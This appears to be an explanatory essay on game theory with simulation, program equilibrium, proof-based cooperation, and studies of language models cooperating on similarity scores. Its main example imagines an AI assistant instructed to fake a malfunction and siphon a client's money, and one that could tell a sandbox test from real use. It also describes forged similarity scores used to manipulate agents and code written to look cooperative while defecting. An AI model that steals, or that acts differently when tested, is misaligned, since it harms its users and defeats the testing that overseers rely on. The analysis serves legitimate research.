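*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest and is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If the assistant does its job, it will make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble will split equally. But Bobble could instead instruct it to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and declines to use the assistant, so neither side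 earns anything.

Bobble therefore shares part of the assistant's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see whether it will steal. The assistant cannot tell the test from real use, or at least cannot behave differently in the two cases.

In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice tests only some of the time and Bobble is honest only some of the time, each mixing its actions just enough to keep the other from settling on one. If Bobble were always honest, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without testing, and then Bobble could steal from her.

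Let d be the probability that Bobble sends a dishonest assistant. If Alice trusts the assistant without testing, she saves $7,000 but loses $100,000 if the assistant is dishonest. Her saving equals her expected loss when d × $100,000 = $7,000, which gives d = 7/100.

An honest assistant earns Bobble $25,000 whether or not Alice tests it. A dishonest one earns Bobble $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she tests it. If she trusts blindly with probability t, the two earn Bobble the same amount on average when t × $150,000 = $25,000, so t is 1/6 and Alice tests with probability 5/6.

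Alice's expected gain is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Both do better than they would without the test, even though Bobble's commitment to honesty is only 93% reliable and Alice doesn't always check it. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players.

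There is also another equilibrium. If Alice is convinced that Bobble will steal, she has no reason to spend $7,000 to check, and if she will walk away regardless, Bobble has no reason to be honest. The arrangement also fails if Bobble hands over fake code, changes the code after sharing it, or builds an assistant that can recognise a test.

Alice also has a commitment problem. If she could commit to testing every time, Bobble would always be honest and she would earn $25,000 − $7,000 = $18,000, $1,750 more than in the equilibrium. She might make this commitment by paying the programmer a non-refundable fee in advance and showing Bobble the receipt.

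### Why cheaper tests don't mean more tests

If the price fell, Alice would test just as often, but Bobble would behave differently.

| Cost of a test | Chance that Bobble is dishonest | Chance that Alice tests | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83.3% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83.3% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83.3% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

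Alice has to test just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. Bobble doesn't pay for the tests, so their price doesn't affect how often she tests. Bobble has to be dishonest just often enough to make a test worth its price to Alice, so his rate of dishonesty falls in proportion to the price. Kovařík and colleagues show that the same pattern holds in every such game, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly. In the trust game, one of these prices is $20,000, where Alice's gain reaches zero. Above that price, she never tests. If somebody paid her to test, she would always do it.

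The testing rate depends on how tempting theft is. If a dishonest assistant could steal only $50,000 for Bobble, Alice could trust it without testing half the time. An observer who sees Alice testing constantly therefore learns what Bobble could gain by cheating, but not how often it cheats.

Bobble also has little reason to make the tests cheap. It earns $25,000 at any test price between zero and $20,000, so only Alice benefits from a lower price. A company in Bobble's position should make its product cheap enough to inspect that customers stay, but it gains nothing by making inspection any cheaper.

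### When the ability to simulate does harm

Outside trust games, Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can help either side at the other's expense. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as guessing a number the other player has chosen, only the simulator can benefit.

Being able to simulate the other player can leave a player worse off, even if using that ability is free and voluntary. In the "commitment game", the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

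| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, because left is better for him whatever the simulator does. She knows this and chooses down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she is going to simulate him, he can choose right instead, and she will see this and choose up, which gives him 2 and her 1. Her ability to see his choice lets him commit, which he couldn't do before. If simulation is free, the original outcome is still possible, although small mistakes by the players would upset it. If somebody pays her to simulate, that outcome is no longer possible. She would rather not have the ability to simulate him, but this doesn't settle whether she could protect herself by refusing to look.

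Something similar happens in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver always simulates the other, the simulated driver can safely plan to go straight, so being predictable is an advantage. The simulating driver is worse off if the other would otherwise have swerved for her.

Simulation can help the simulator when the main danger is a failure to coordinate. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers a boxing match. If they play the mixed equilibrium, they may end up in different places, and on average both do worse than if they went together to either event. If she always simulates him, they will both go to the boxing match, which isn't her first choice but is better for her than the mixed equilibrium.

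In another game, simulation hurts both players. The first player invites a partner to join a business that will earn each of them 100. The partner keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the first player guesses the password, he gets 200 and the partner loses 10, but if he guesses wrong, he goes to prison and loses 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If he can cheaply simulate the partner's choice of password, he will steal the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the invitation, so both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

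Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which neither player can profit unless simulation has an intermediate price. If the price is too high, the simulator never simulates and the game is unfair to her; if it is too low, she always simulates and the game is unfair to the other player. In either case, the disadvantaged player opts out. They also prove that there is probably no efficient general method for deciding whether simulation will leave both players at least as well off. When the price of simulation is low and the payoffs contain no coincidences, however, the equilibria are easy to find and compare.

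### A commitment to a probability

The $7,000 test showed Alice exactly what the assistant would do. A program can avoid revealing its exact choice by basing it on randomness that nobody else can predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a simulator who learns only how likely the program is to choose each action.

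In their version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000 for an investment that his robot will manage. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bob gains it. Alice can test the robot for $2,000. If the test could reveal what the robot was going to do, she and Bob could reach the same kind of equilibrium as Alice and Bobble, but cooperation breaks down when the test reveals only a probability.

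Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He can do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice tests it, she will still trust it, because her expected gain is 0.99 × $20,000 − 0.01 × $100,000 = $18,800. Bob's expected gain rises from $20,000 to $20,800.

The same reasoning applies to a rate of 98%, and to every lower rate at which Alice would still trust the robot. At 85% she expects a profit of exactly $2,000, just enough to cover the test. Bob can go lower still, because by the time she sees the result she has already spent the $2,000 and can't get it back. She will trust the robot as long as she expects anything more than zero from doing so, which is true down to a cooperation rate of 100/120, or 83.3%. There Bob expects about $33,300 and Alice expects nothing. (Kovařík and colleagues assume that she then trusts him, since she is indifferent.)

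This makes the test worthless. If Alice finds an 83.3% robot, she breaks even on the loan, and if she finds one that always steals, she walks away. Either way she has lost the $2,000 she paid for the test, so she won't buy it. Without a test, Bob's best robot is one that always steals. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both end up with nothing.

Bob loses the whole deal because he can weaken his commitment little by little. The manufacturer who could choose any output had a similar problem, since her rival had no reason to check an output she could freely adjust. Bobble could either be honest or steal, and Alice's test revealed which it had chosen, so it could not weaken its commitment slightly in its own favor.

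Kovařík and colleagues prove that testing for probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides if the simulated player can see the simulator's move before acting. The robot in the trust game is effectively in this position, since its action matters only if Alice has already trusted it. A well-informed robot can treat Alice badly after every move except the one Bob wants her to make, and make that move only slightly better for her. She ends up with no more than she could have secured alone, so she has no gain to offset the cost of a test.

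### Room for partial trust

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell. For example, she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, which reduces both the profits and the amount the robot could steal. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
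| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can still replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, but he now has a reason not to lower the rate as far as before. If q is the robot's cooperation rate, Alice expects 120q − 100 from full trust and 35q − 25 from partial trust, in thousands of dollars. Full trust is better for her only if q is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below that, a test will lead her to trust him only partially, and his expected gain will drop from about $29,400 to about $11,800. At 88.2%, Alice expects to make about $5,900 on the loan, which is more than the test costs.

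In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice tests about 31% of the time, then fully trusts the 88.2% robot or walks away from the one that always defects. When she doesn't test, she trusts partially. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Partial trust helps because it gives Alice a better fallback than walking away. This only works if partial trust offers a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Bob must also value full trust enough to stay honest for it, or he would settle for a less cooperative robot and partial trust. A bank that starts a new customer on a small credit limit resembles Alice in some ways, but the customer usually knows the limit, so she can behave well until it rises.

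If one side needs privacy, learning only the probabilities can also be better for both sides than learning the exact action. In the password game, a partner might choose a password by picking four letters at random. Simulating this method reveals only that every password is equally likely, so the partner can let anybody do it and the business can go ahead.

### A simulator who never holds out

Both papers on simulation assume that the simulator always responds to what she learns in the way that is best for her at that point, so she never carries out a threat that would leave her worse off. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

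Bob's robot can drop from 100% to 83.3% cooperation only because of this assumption. Suppose Alice could bind herself to reject any tested robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time. Bob would then do best to send a robot that cooperates 95% of the time, and occasionally one that always steals. If a test costs $2,000 and Alice has no option of partial trust, then in one equilibrium Bob sends the stealing robot 2% of the time and Alice tests 76% of the time. She gains about $11,700 on average and he gains $24,000, whereas both would get nothing without her commitment.

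To keep that commitment, Alice would have to turn away a 90% robot that she had tested and expected to earn her $8,000. Like the misread victim, she would benefit from having her standard but lose by enforcing it, so a follower of causal decision theory would lend the money. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues considers a much weaker kind of resistance, in which Alice refuses only when she is exactly indifferent. Bob could overcome that by making his robot very slightly more cooperative.

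The same assumption determines what happens when a simulator examines someone who is threatening her. If she finds that the threatener will follow through, and refusing would leave her worse off than giving in, she gives in. A threatener who expects her to look can therefore gain from being firmly committed, as the simulated driver does in Chicken. Neither paper's models can be used to judge whether she should have a policy of refusing, because they contain no player who could follow one.

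For these commitments to influence the other side's choices, the threatener would need a way to learn the threatened person's policy, and Bob would need a way to learn Alice's 95% standard before he built his robot. Both papers let only one side inspect the other, unlike research on programs that read each other. Alice can test the robot as often as she likes, but Bob has only her word that she would turn down $8,000.

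## How can two agents rely on each other when neither can simulate the other in full?

Alice could simulate Bobble's assistant because the assistant wasn't trying to simulate her. If each side decides by simulating the other, neither computation ends. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each is instructed to run the other and make the same move. The first program starts a copy of the second, which starts a copy of the first, which starts another copy of the second. Faster computers don't help, because every copy is waiting for another one to finish.

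The two programs may both be disposed to cooperate. Each has a conditional commitment, like Gauthier's constrained maximizers. But each condition refers to the other, so cooperation requires a way to settle both at once.

Game theorists study this problem through "program games", in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. The players cannot change their programs afterwards, so neither can break a commitment once the other has honoured it, and the only remaining question is which program to submit. In the examples below, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

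### Programs that recognise their own copies

The simplest solution requires no simulation. A player submits a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

R. Preston McAfee described the idea in 1984, and several others reinvented it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named it "program equilibrium" and proved what game theorists call a "folk theorem", a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. With suitable programs, players can sustain any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, provided each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff.

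Unfortunately, the programs have to match exactly. In *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on several of the alternatives, points out that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. So would a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Looser tests of the text can accept programs that defect. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

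Exact matching suits players who can agree beforehand on the exact text of their programs. Each program needs the other's complete code but doesn't have to understand it. A partial model isn't enough, because a missing line might be the one that makes the other program defect.

### Copying, with a small chance of trust

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that simulates the other program and uses a random draw to keep the two from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies what that program does.

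Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 0.05. Each copy has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is 1/0.05 = 20 levels long on average, counting the real program as the first. Fewer than one chain in 100 has more than 100 levels. The last copy cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each level above copies that move, up to the real program. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if their code or values of ε differ. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

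How large can ε be before somebody takes advantage of it? A program that always defects gets 5 when the copying program cooperates without looking and 1 when it looks. It expects

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is less than 3 as long as ε is below 1/2. At 0.05 the defector expects only 1.2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose a program defects with probability q each time anybody runs it. The copying program looks with probability 1 − ε and sees a separate run, so it defects with probability p = (1 − ε)q. The occasional defector expects

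3(1 − q)(1 − p) + 5q(1 − p) + qp, which simplifies to 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

When q is small, the last term is negligible, so occasional defection raises the payoff if 3ε is greater than 1. The largest ε that deters every kind of defection is therefore 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for instance, constant defection yields only 2.6, but defecting one time in six yields 3.017. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same kind of test to a three-player dilemma in which each program copies one of the others at random. With that paper's payoffs, the limit is again 1/3.

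This program also deals with the gradual weakening that ruined Bob's loan from Alice, because it penalises small lapses in proportion to their size. If a player lowers her cooperation rate from 100% to 99%, the program defects against her about 0.95% of the time, and her expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.991.

### When each copy may be slightly wrong

So far the copying program has been able to run its opponent perfectly. Someone with a partial model will sometimes get the wrong answer, and the error can travel up the chain. Let m be the chance that a program misreads what the level below it does, and let x be the resulting rate of defection when two copying programs meet. Then

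x = (1 − ε)(m + (1 − 2m)x).

The table uses this formula with a 1% chance of misreading at each level. The third column assumes perfect reading.

| ε | Average number of levels | Payoff of a program that always defects | Defection between two copying programs when m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.80 | 3.7% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 2.32 | 2.0% |

At ε = 0.05, an error rate of one in 100 causes defection about one time in seven, because a mistake at any of about 20 levels of simulation can reach the top. The equilibrium also breaks down. Each player expects a payoff of 2.84, but a player who switched to a program that always cooperates would expect 2.97, because her program would no longer pass errors on. Her opponent would then do best to defect.

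Raising ε to about 0.33 fixes this. The chains are then short enough, and the program forgiving enough, that neither player gains by changing programs, and each cooperates 98% of the time. In this game, at least, a player with an unreliable model can keep the conditional commitment but has reason to trust outright more often, up to the point where trusting invites exploitation.

### Proof instead of simulation

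A program can sometimes learn what another will do by reading its code rather than running it, as the buyer did with the seller's bidding software. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use this idea to design programs that cooperate. Their best-known program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

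FairBot defects against a program that always defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. A theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s resolves this. A formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that if such a system can prove, for a particular statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself.

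If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find this proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperate itself. The statement would then be true. The formal system can carry out this argument, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate without either having to run the other or go first.

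The argument assumes that the programs have unlimited time to search for proofs. Real machines have limited memory and speed, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits. Two programs of this kind still cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, even if different people wrote them. A bounded agent can therefore rely on a counterpart it cannot simulate, because a proof about a program can be much shorter than a record of everything the program does.

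As long as its proofs are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, whereas Oesterheld's copying program does so with probability ε. But FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will too. It cannot prove this about a program that cooperates 99% of the time, so it always defects against that program. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

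A few readable lines of another agent's program are enough to prove what it will decide, if those lines control the decision and nothing else in the program can override them. Without those lines, knowing nearly all the rest of the program would not support a proof.

### Watching a simulation together

The two agents can also look at the same simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that holds both agents' code, runs them against each other, and shows them the result before they play.

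If there is only a single simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. But suppose that the simulated copies also watch a simulation before they act, and so do the copies inside that one. The device that runs the simulations has a 1% chance of refusing each request, so the nesting eventually stops, after an average of 99 simulations.

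An agent that has just watched a series of copies cooperate cannot tell whether it is real or whether other agents are watching it in turn. The chance that it is real is 1%. Kovarik and colleagues assume that only real actions affect the payoffs, so a simulated agent cares about its own choice only because of its influence on those watching. Suppose both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless you have seen a defection". With the payoffs used here, defecting gains the agent 2 if it is real. If it is simulated, everyone watching will defect, and its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. Its expected gain from defecting is

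0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96,

so it cooperates. The same calculation works for any refusal rate up to one-half.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with no fixed end. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Existing results about repeated games therefore carry over, including some that allow extortion. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect permanently if the other resists. The victim would average about 2.7 and the extortionist about 3.2. Resisting would leave the victim with about 1, so giving in is also an equilibrium.

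Joint simulation requires both agents to trust the device and give it code that it can run. The copies must also be indistinguishable from the real agents. If every simulation lacked some detail, such as the day's news, an agent that noticed that detail would know it was real and could safely defect, just as it could after a single simulation.

### What simulation cannot sustain

Oesterheld's copying program may never finish when there are three players. If it simulates both of the others each time it runs a simulation, each copy can start two more, and the number of copies tends to double at every level. When ε, the probability that a copy acts without simulating, is 0.05, the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending.

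Cooper and colleagues fix this by making each program set at the start how many levels deep it will go. The program reads through a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and its depth is the number of entries it passed. It then gives each copy the same list with at least the first entry removed, so every copy has fewer levels left than the program that started it. The expected running time would still be infinite for small ε, but most of the simulations are duplicates, so storing and reusing their results makes it finite.

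What these programs can achieve depends on whether they all see the same random numbers. If they do, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem nearly as broad as Tennenholtz's, and in one respect broader. Without matching their code, the players can sustain any average payoffs they could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold her to.

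Agents with only private random numbers cannot reach some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, and the honest ones get nothing. At most two can do this, and pirate 1 has first pick. The only protection is for two pirates to hire a lawyer, who enforces an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9 after his fee.

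Suppose pirate 1 writes a program that uses one private random number to steal three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two runs simulations and catches him with a probability of at most three-quarters. They draw their random numbers separately, so the probability that both catch him and hire the lawyer is only 9/16. He expects 10.75 pieces, more than his honest share of 10. If the others respond by stealing too, he still expects 10.66.

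This calculation applies to Cooper and colleagues' own programs, but they also prove that no programs that learn about each other only by running each other can keep all three pirates honest without shared randomness. The proof excludes programs that punish by refusing to finish. Programs that check whether each other's code matches exactly can keep the pirates honest without shared randomness. The simulation-based programs fail because it takes two pirates to punish a thief, and neither knows what the other has seen. When the effects of separate punishments add up, the punishers don't need to coordinate. Private randomness is then enough to sustain every outcome that is feasible without coordination and leaves each player strictly better off than the others could force her to be.

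Even with two players, one simulation may not be enough. In another of their examples, a sender has $3, which she can keep or pass to a receiver. If she passes it on, it doubles to $6, and the receiver can either be fair and return $4 or keep everything. Suppose he keeps everything with probability q, and the sender's program runs his once and passes the money on only if that run is fair. His expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. At q = 0.25 this is $2.25, more than the $2 he would get by always being fair. If her program passes the money on only after two fair runs, his expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which never exceeds $2. The second run removes his reason to cheat, although she still can't know what he will do this time.

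### Showing private information only to those who deserve it

A negotiator who knows the other side's program may still need to know how strong its army is or how much it would pay, and the other side may have good reasons not to say. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends conditional commitments to cover this private information.

They adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. The numbers here are invented. The whole territory is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 wins 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, so war is worth 0.7 to the strong type and 0.3 to the weak. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.3. A weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1's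 expected payoff is 0.58. Offering 0.7 would satisfy both types but leave country 1 with only 0.3.

If country 1 knew its rival was strong, it could offer 0.8, and both sides would do better than by fighting. The rival could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could use for a sneak attack. If the attack would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.3, proving its strength and receiving 0.8 would leave it with 0.5, so it would rather fight.

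DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that controls what that side does and who sees its private information. Country 2's device opens its bases to inspectors if and only if country 1's device commits it to the agreed split and rules out the sneak attack. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2 discloses nothing and responds in whatever way holds country 1 to the lowest payoff. Refusing to disclose is part of the punishment because a rival who knew the punisher's private information could often evade the punishment.

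With such devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome, fully efficient or not, in which each player expects, given only its own private information, at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. Earlier work by Françoise Forges did not include verified disclosure, so players could lie about themselves and an agreement also had to make lying unprofitable. These devices remove that constraint because they can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

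The basic version compares devices by identity, so it is as fragile as exact matching. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a version from programs that extend Oesterheld's, using shared randomness to make all the simulations stop at the same depth. In that version, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

The order of disclosure helps an agent with a partial model. Country 1 can commit before it knows how strong its rival is, because its commitment specifies what it will do in either case. It does have to verify the rival's device first. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such conditional commitments require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' ways of committing may be incompatible.

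### What language models do with a similarity score

A single score for how similar a counterpart is to you is a much thinner kind of evidence about it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave such scores to nine language models playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The prompt stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and said that both agents saw the score and that each was trying to maximise its own points. Each model answered ten times at each similarity level.

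If the counterpart makes the same choice as you with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating has an expected value of 2b and defecting has a value of 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one-half. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects whatever the value of b, unless its choice affects the other agent's.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on causal grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. When the researchers increased the benefits of cooperation so that the theoretical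 threshold fell to 20% and then 10%, three of the models that had responded to similarity began cooperating nearly every time at scores between 10% and 30%.

These models in effect followed a conditional policy based on a very partial model of the other agent, and their thresholds were roughly sensible. They were much worse at judging whether the score was informative. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score came from. Two of the tests consisted of random die rolls and coin tosses, which don't measure how an agent makes decisions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

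The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four tests, and let the models play. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and an average of 2 means that everyone cooperated.

| Source of the score | Average payoff when the score was the measured agreement between answers | Average payoff when the models judged their own similarity |
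|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row is the most worrying. The models gave quite different answers to the exam questions, and they hardly cooperated when they saw the measured agreement. When each model instead judged the similarity by reading the other's answers and reasoning, it usually found a close resemblance and cooperated. Even a real resemblance could be misleading. On the other three tests, measured agreement was at least 62% for every pair of models, including pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected no matter how similar its opponent was said to be.

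Kundu and colleagues warn that a similarity score may work only as a persuasive label, and that someone could forge one to manipulate an agent. An agent that cooperates above some threshold should therefore ask how often counterparts with that score have actually cooperated in similar situations. Many of the models mistakenly treated the score as the b in the formula.

### Programs that a language model can read

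Language models can also read another agent's rules if someone writes them out. A trained neural network's policy consists of millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace these numbers with source code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a program to respond to it, then revises that program using scores from trial games and tests of whether the code runs properly. The agents take turns, each responding to the other's latest version.

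Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several simple coordination games and a grid task in which agents must work together to gather food. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented a study of "open-source games" at NeurIPS in 2025, with first using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. In that study, the researchers mainly prompted the models to reason about the code they saw, without the repeated cycle of testing and revision.

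A language model that reads the other agent's code can recognise that two differently worded programs do the same thing, which exact matching cannot. It can also assess code that nobody could formally verify, whereas FairBot requires proof. But it can be wrong. Suppose that each of two conditional cooperators uses a language model that judges any program correctly with probability r, and cooperates only if the verdict is favourable. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and independent errors, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3r − r². A program that always defects has an expected payoff of 5 − 4r against either of them. Conditional cooperation therefore gives the higher expected payoff against such an agent when r is above about 0.63.

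That is a modest requirement for honest code, but r is likely to be lower for code written to look cooperative. Lin and colleagues' tasks don't measure this, since agents that need to coordinate have little to gain by deceiving each other. Before relying on such a reader in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent would need to know how well it does against programs like the winner of the early tournament, which contained the words expected of a cooperative program but defected.

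## Can it hurt to know more about the other party?

An agent that reads its counterpart's code more accurately can usually cooperate with it more safely. In some problems, though, an agent does worse because it can work out what the other side has done. In the earlier example of the simulator who would rather not be able to simulate, the counterpart took advantage of her knowledge. In the next case, the counterpart has nothing to gain, and the agent loses the money because of its own reasoning.

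### Calculating what the predictor did

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem now called "agent simulates predictor". The payoffs are the usual ones, but the agent is a program running on a much faster machine than the predictor's. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it reasons about the agent's code instead. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation before it chooses.

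1. The agent runs the calculation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The agent takes both boxes in either case.
3. The predictor is too slow to find out what the agent will see, but it doesn't need to. It can prove from the agent's code that the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees.
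4. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A slower agent with the same policy-based theory cannot complete the first step. It knows only that the forecast depends on its decision, so it takes one box and finds $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the faster agent gets.

By calculating the predictor's output, the fast agent learns what is in the opaque box, as if it were transparent. Under functional decision theory, she should still take only one box, but this is harder when she has learned the contents from a calculation. She can easily imagine seeing something different in a transparent box, but the output of the predictor's program is a mathematical fact. To ignore it, she has to suppose that the calculation she just did had a different result.

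*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) makes the case precise with two programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

In the first version, the predictor has Peano arithmetic and unlimited time, while the agent has ZFC and limited time. The agent can't repeat the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right about it. It then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the box is full. In the second version, the agent and predictor swap axioms and time limits. The agent has time to repeat the predictor's search, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor is reliable. It takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

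A reader of the post replied that an agent may be right to take both boxes if its axioms can't even show that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Even so, the two versions distinguish two kinds of knowledge about the predictor. The agent benefits from knowing that the predictor is reliable but is hurt by knowing what the predictor did.

### Choosing the policy before using the knowledge

The obvious remedy is to choose a policy before doing the damaging calculation. Abram Demski worked this out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) for a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. That policy then determines how the agent uses the better beliefs that come later.

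Suppose the predictor has an hour to think and the agent has a day. If the agent chooses its policy in the first minute, the predictor can reproduce that minute and see which policy the agent chose. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast, so it expects that a policy of taking one box will lead to a full box, and it adopts that policy. Whatever it works out during the rest of the day makes no difference.

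An agent that chooses its policy early can also tailor it closely to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time, which is worth almost $50 more than always taking one box. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the best policy is to take one box every time.

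If the agent chooses after one second, it may not have noticed that the predictor responds to policies and could choose something foolish, but after two hours it will already know the forecast. Demski offers no principled way to find the right moment in between. He calls the method a "dirty trick", but says it solves more problems than any other he knows of.

In another case, an agent loses money by choosing its policy early. A stranger asks you for $100. He says he looked up a digit of pi that would take your computer an hour to work out, and that if it had been even, he would have given you $10,000, provided he expected you to pay when it was odd. The digit was odd. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an agent that chose its policy in the first minute of that hour will pay.

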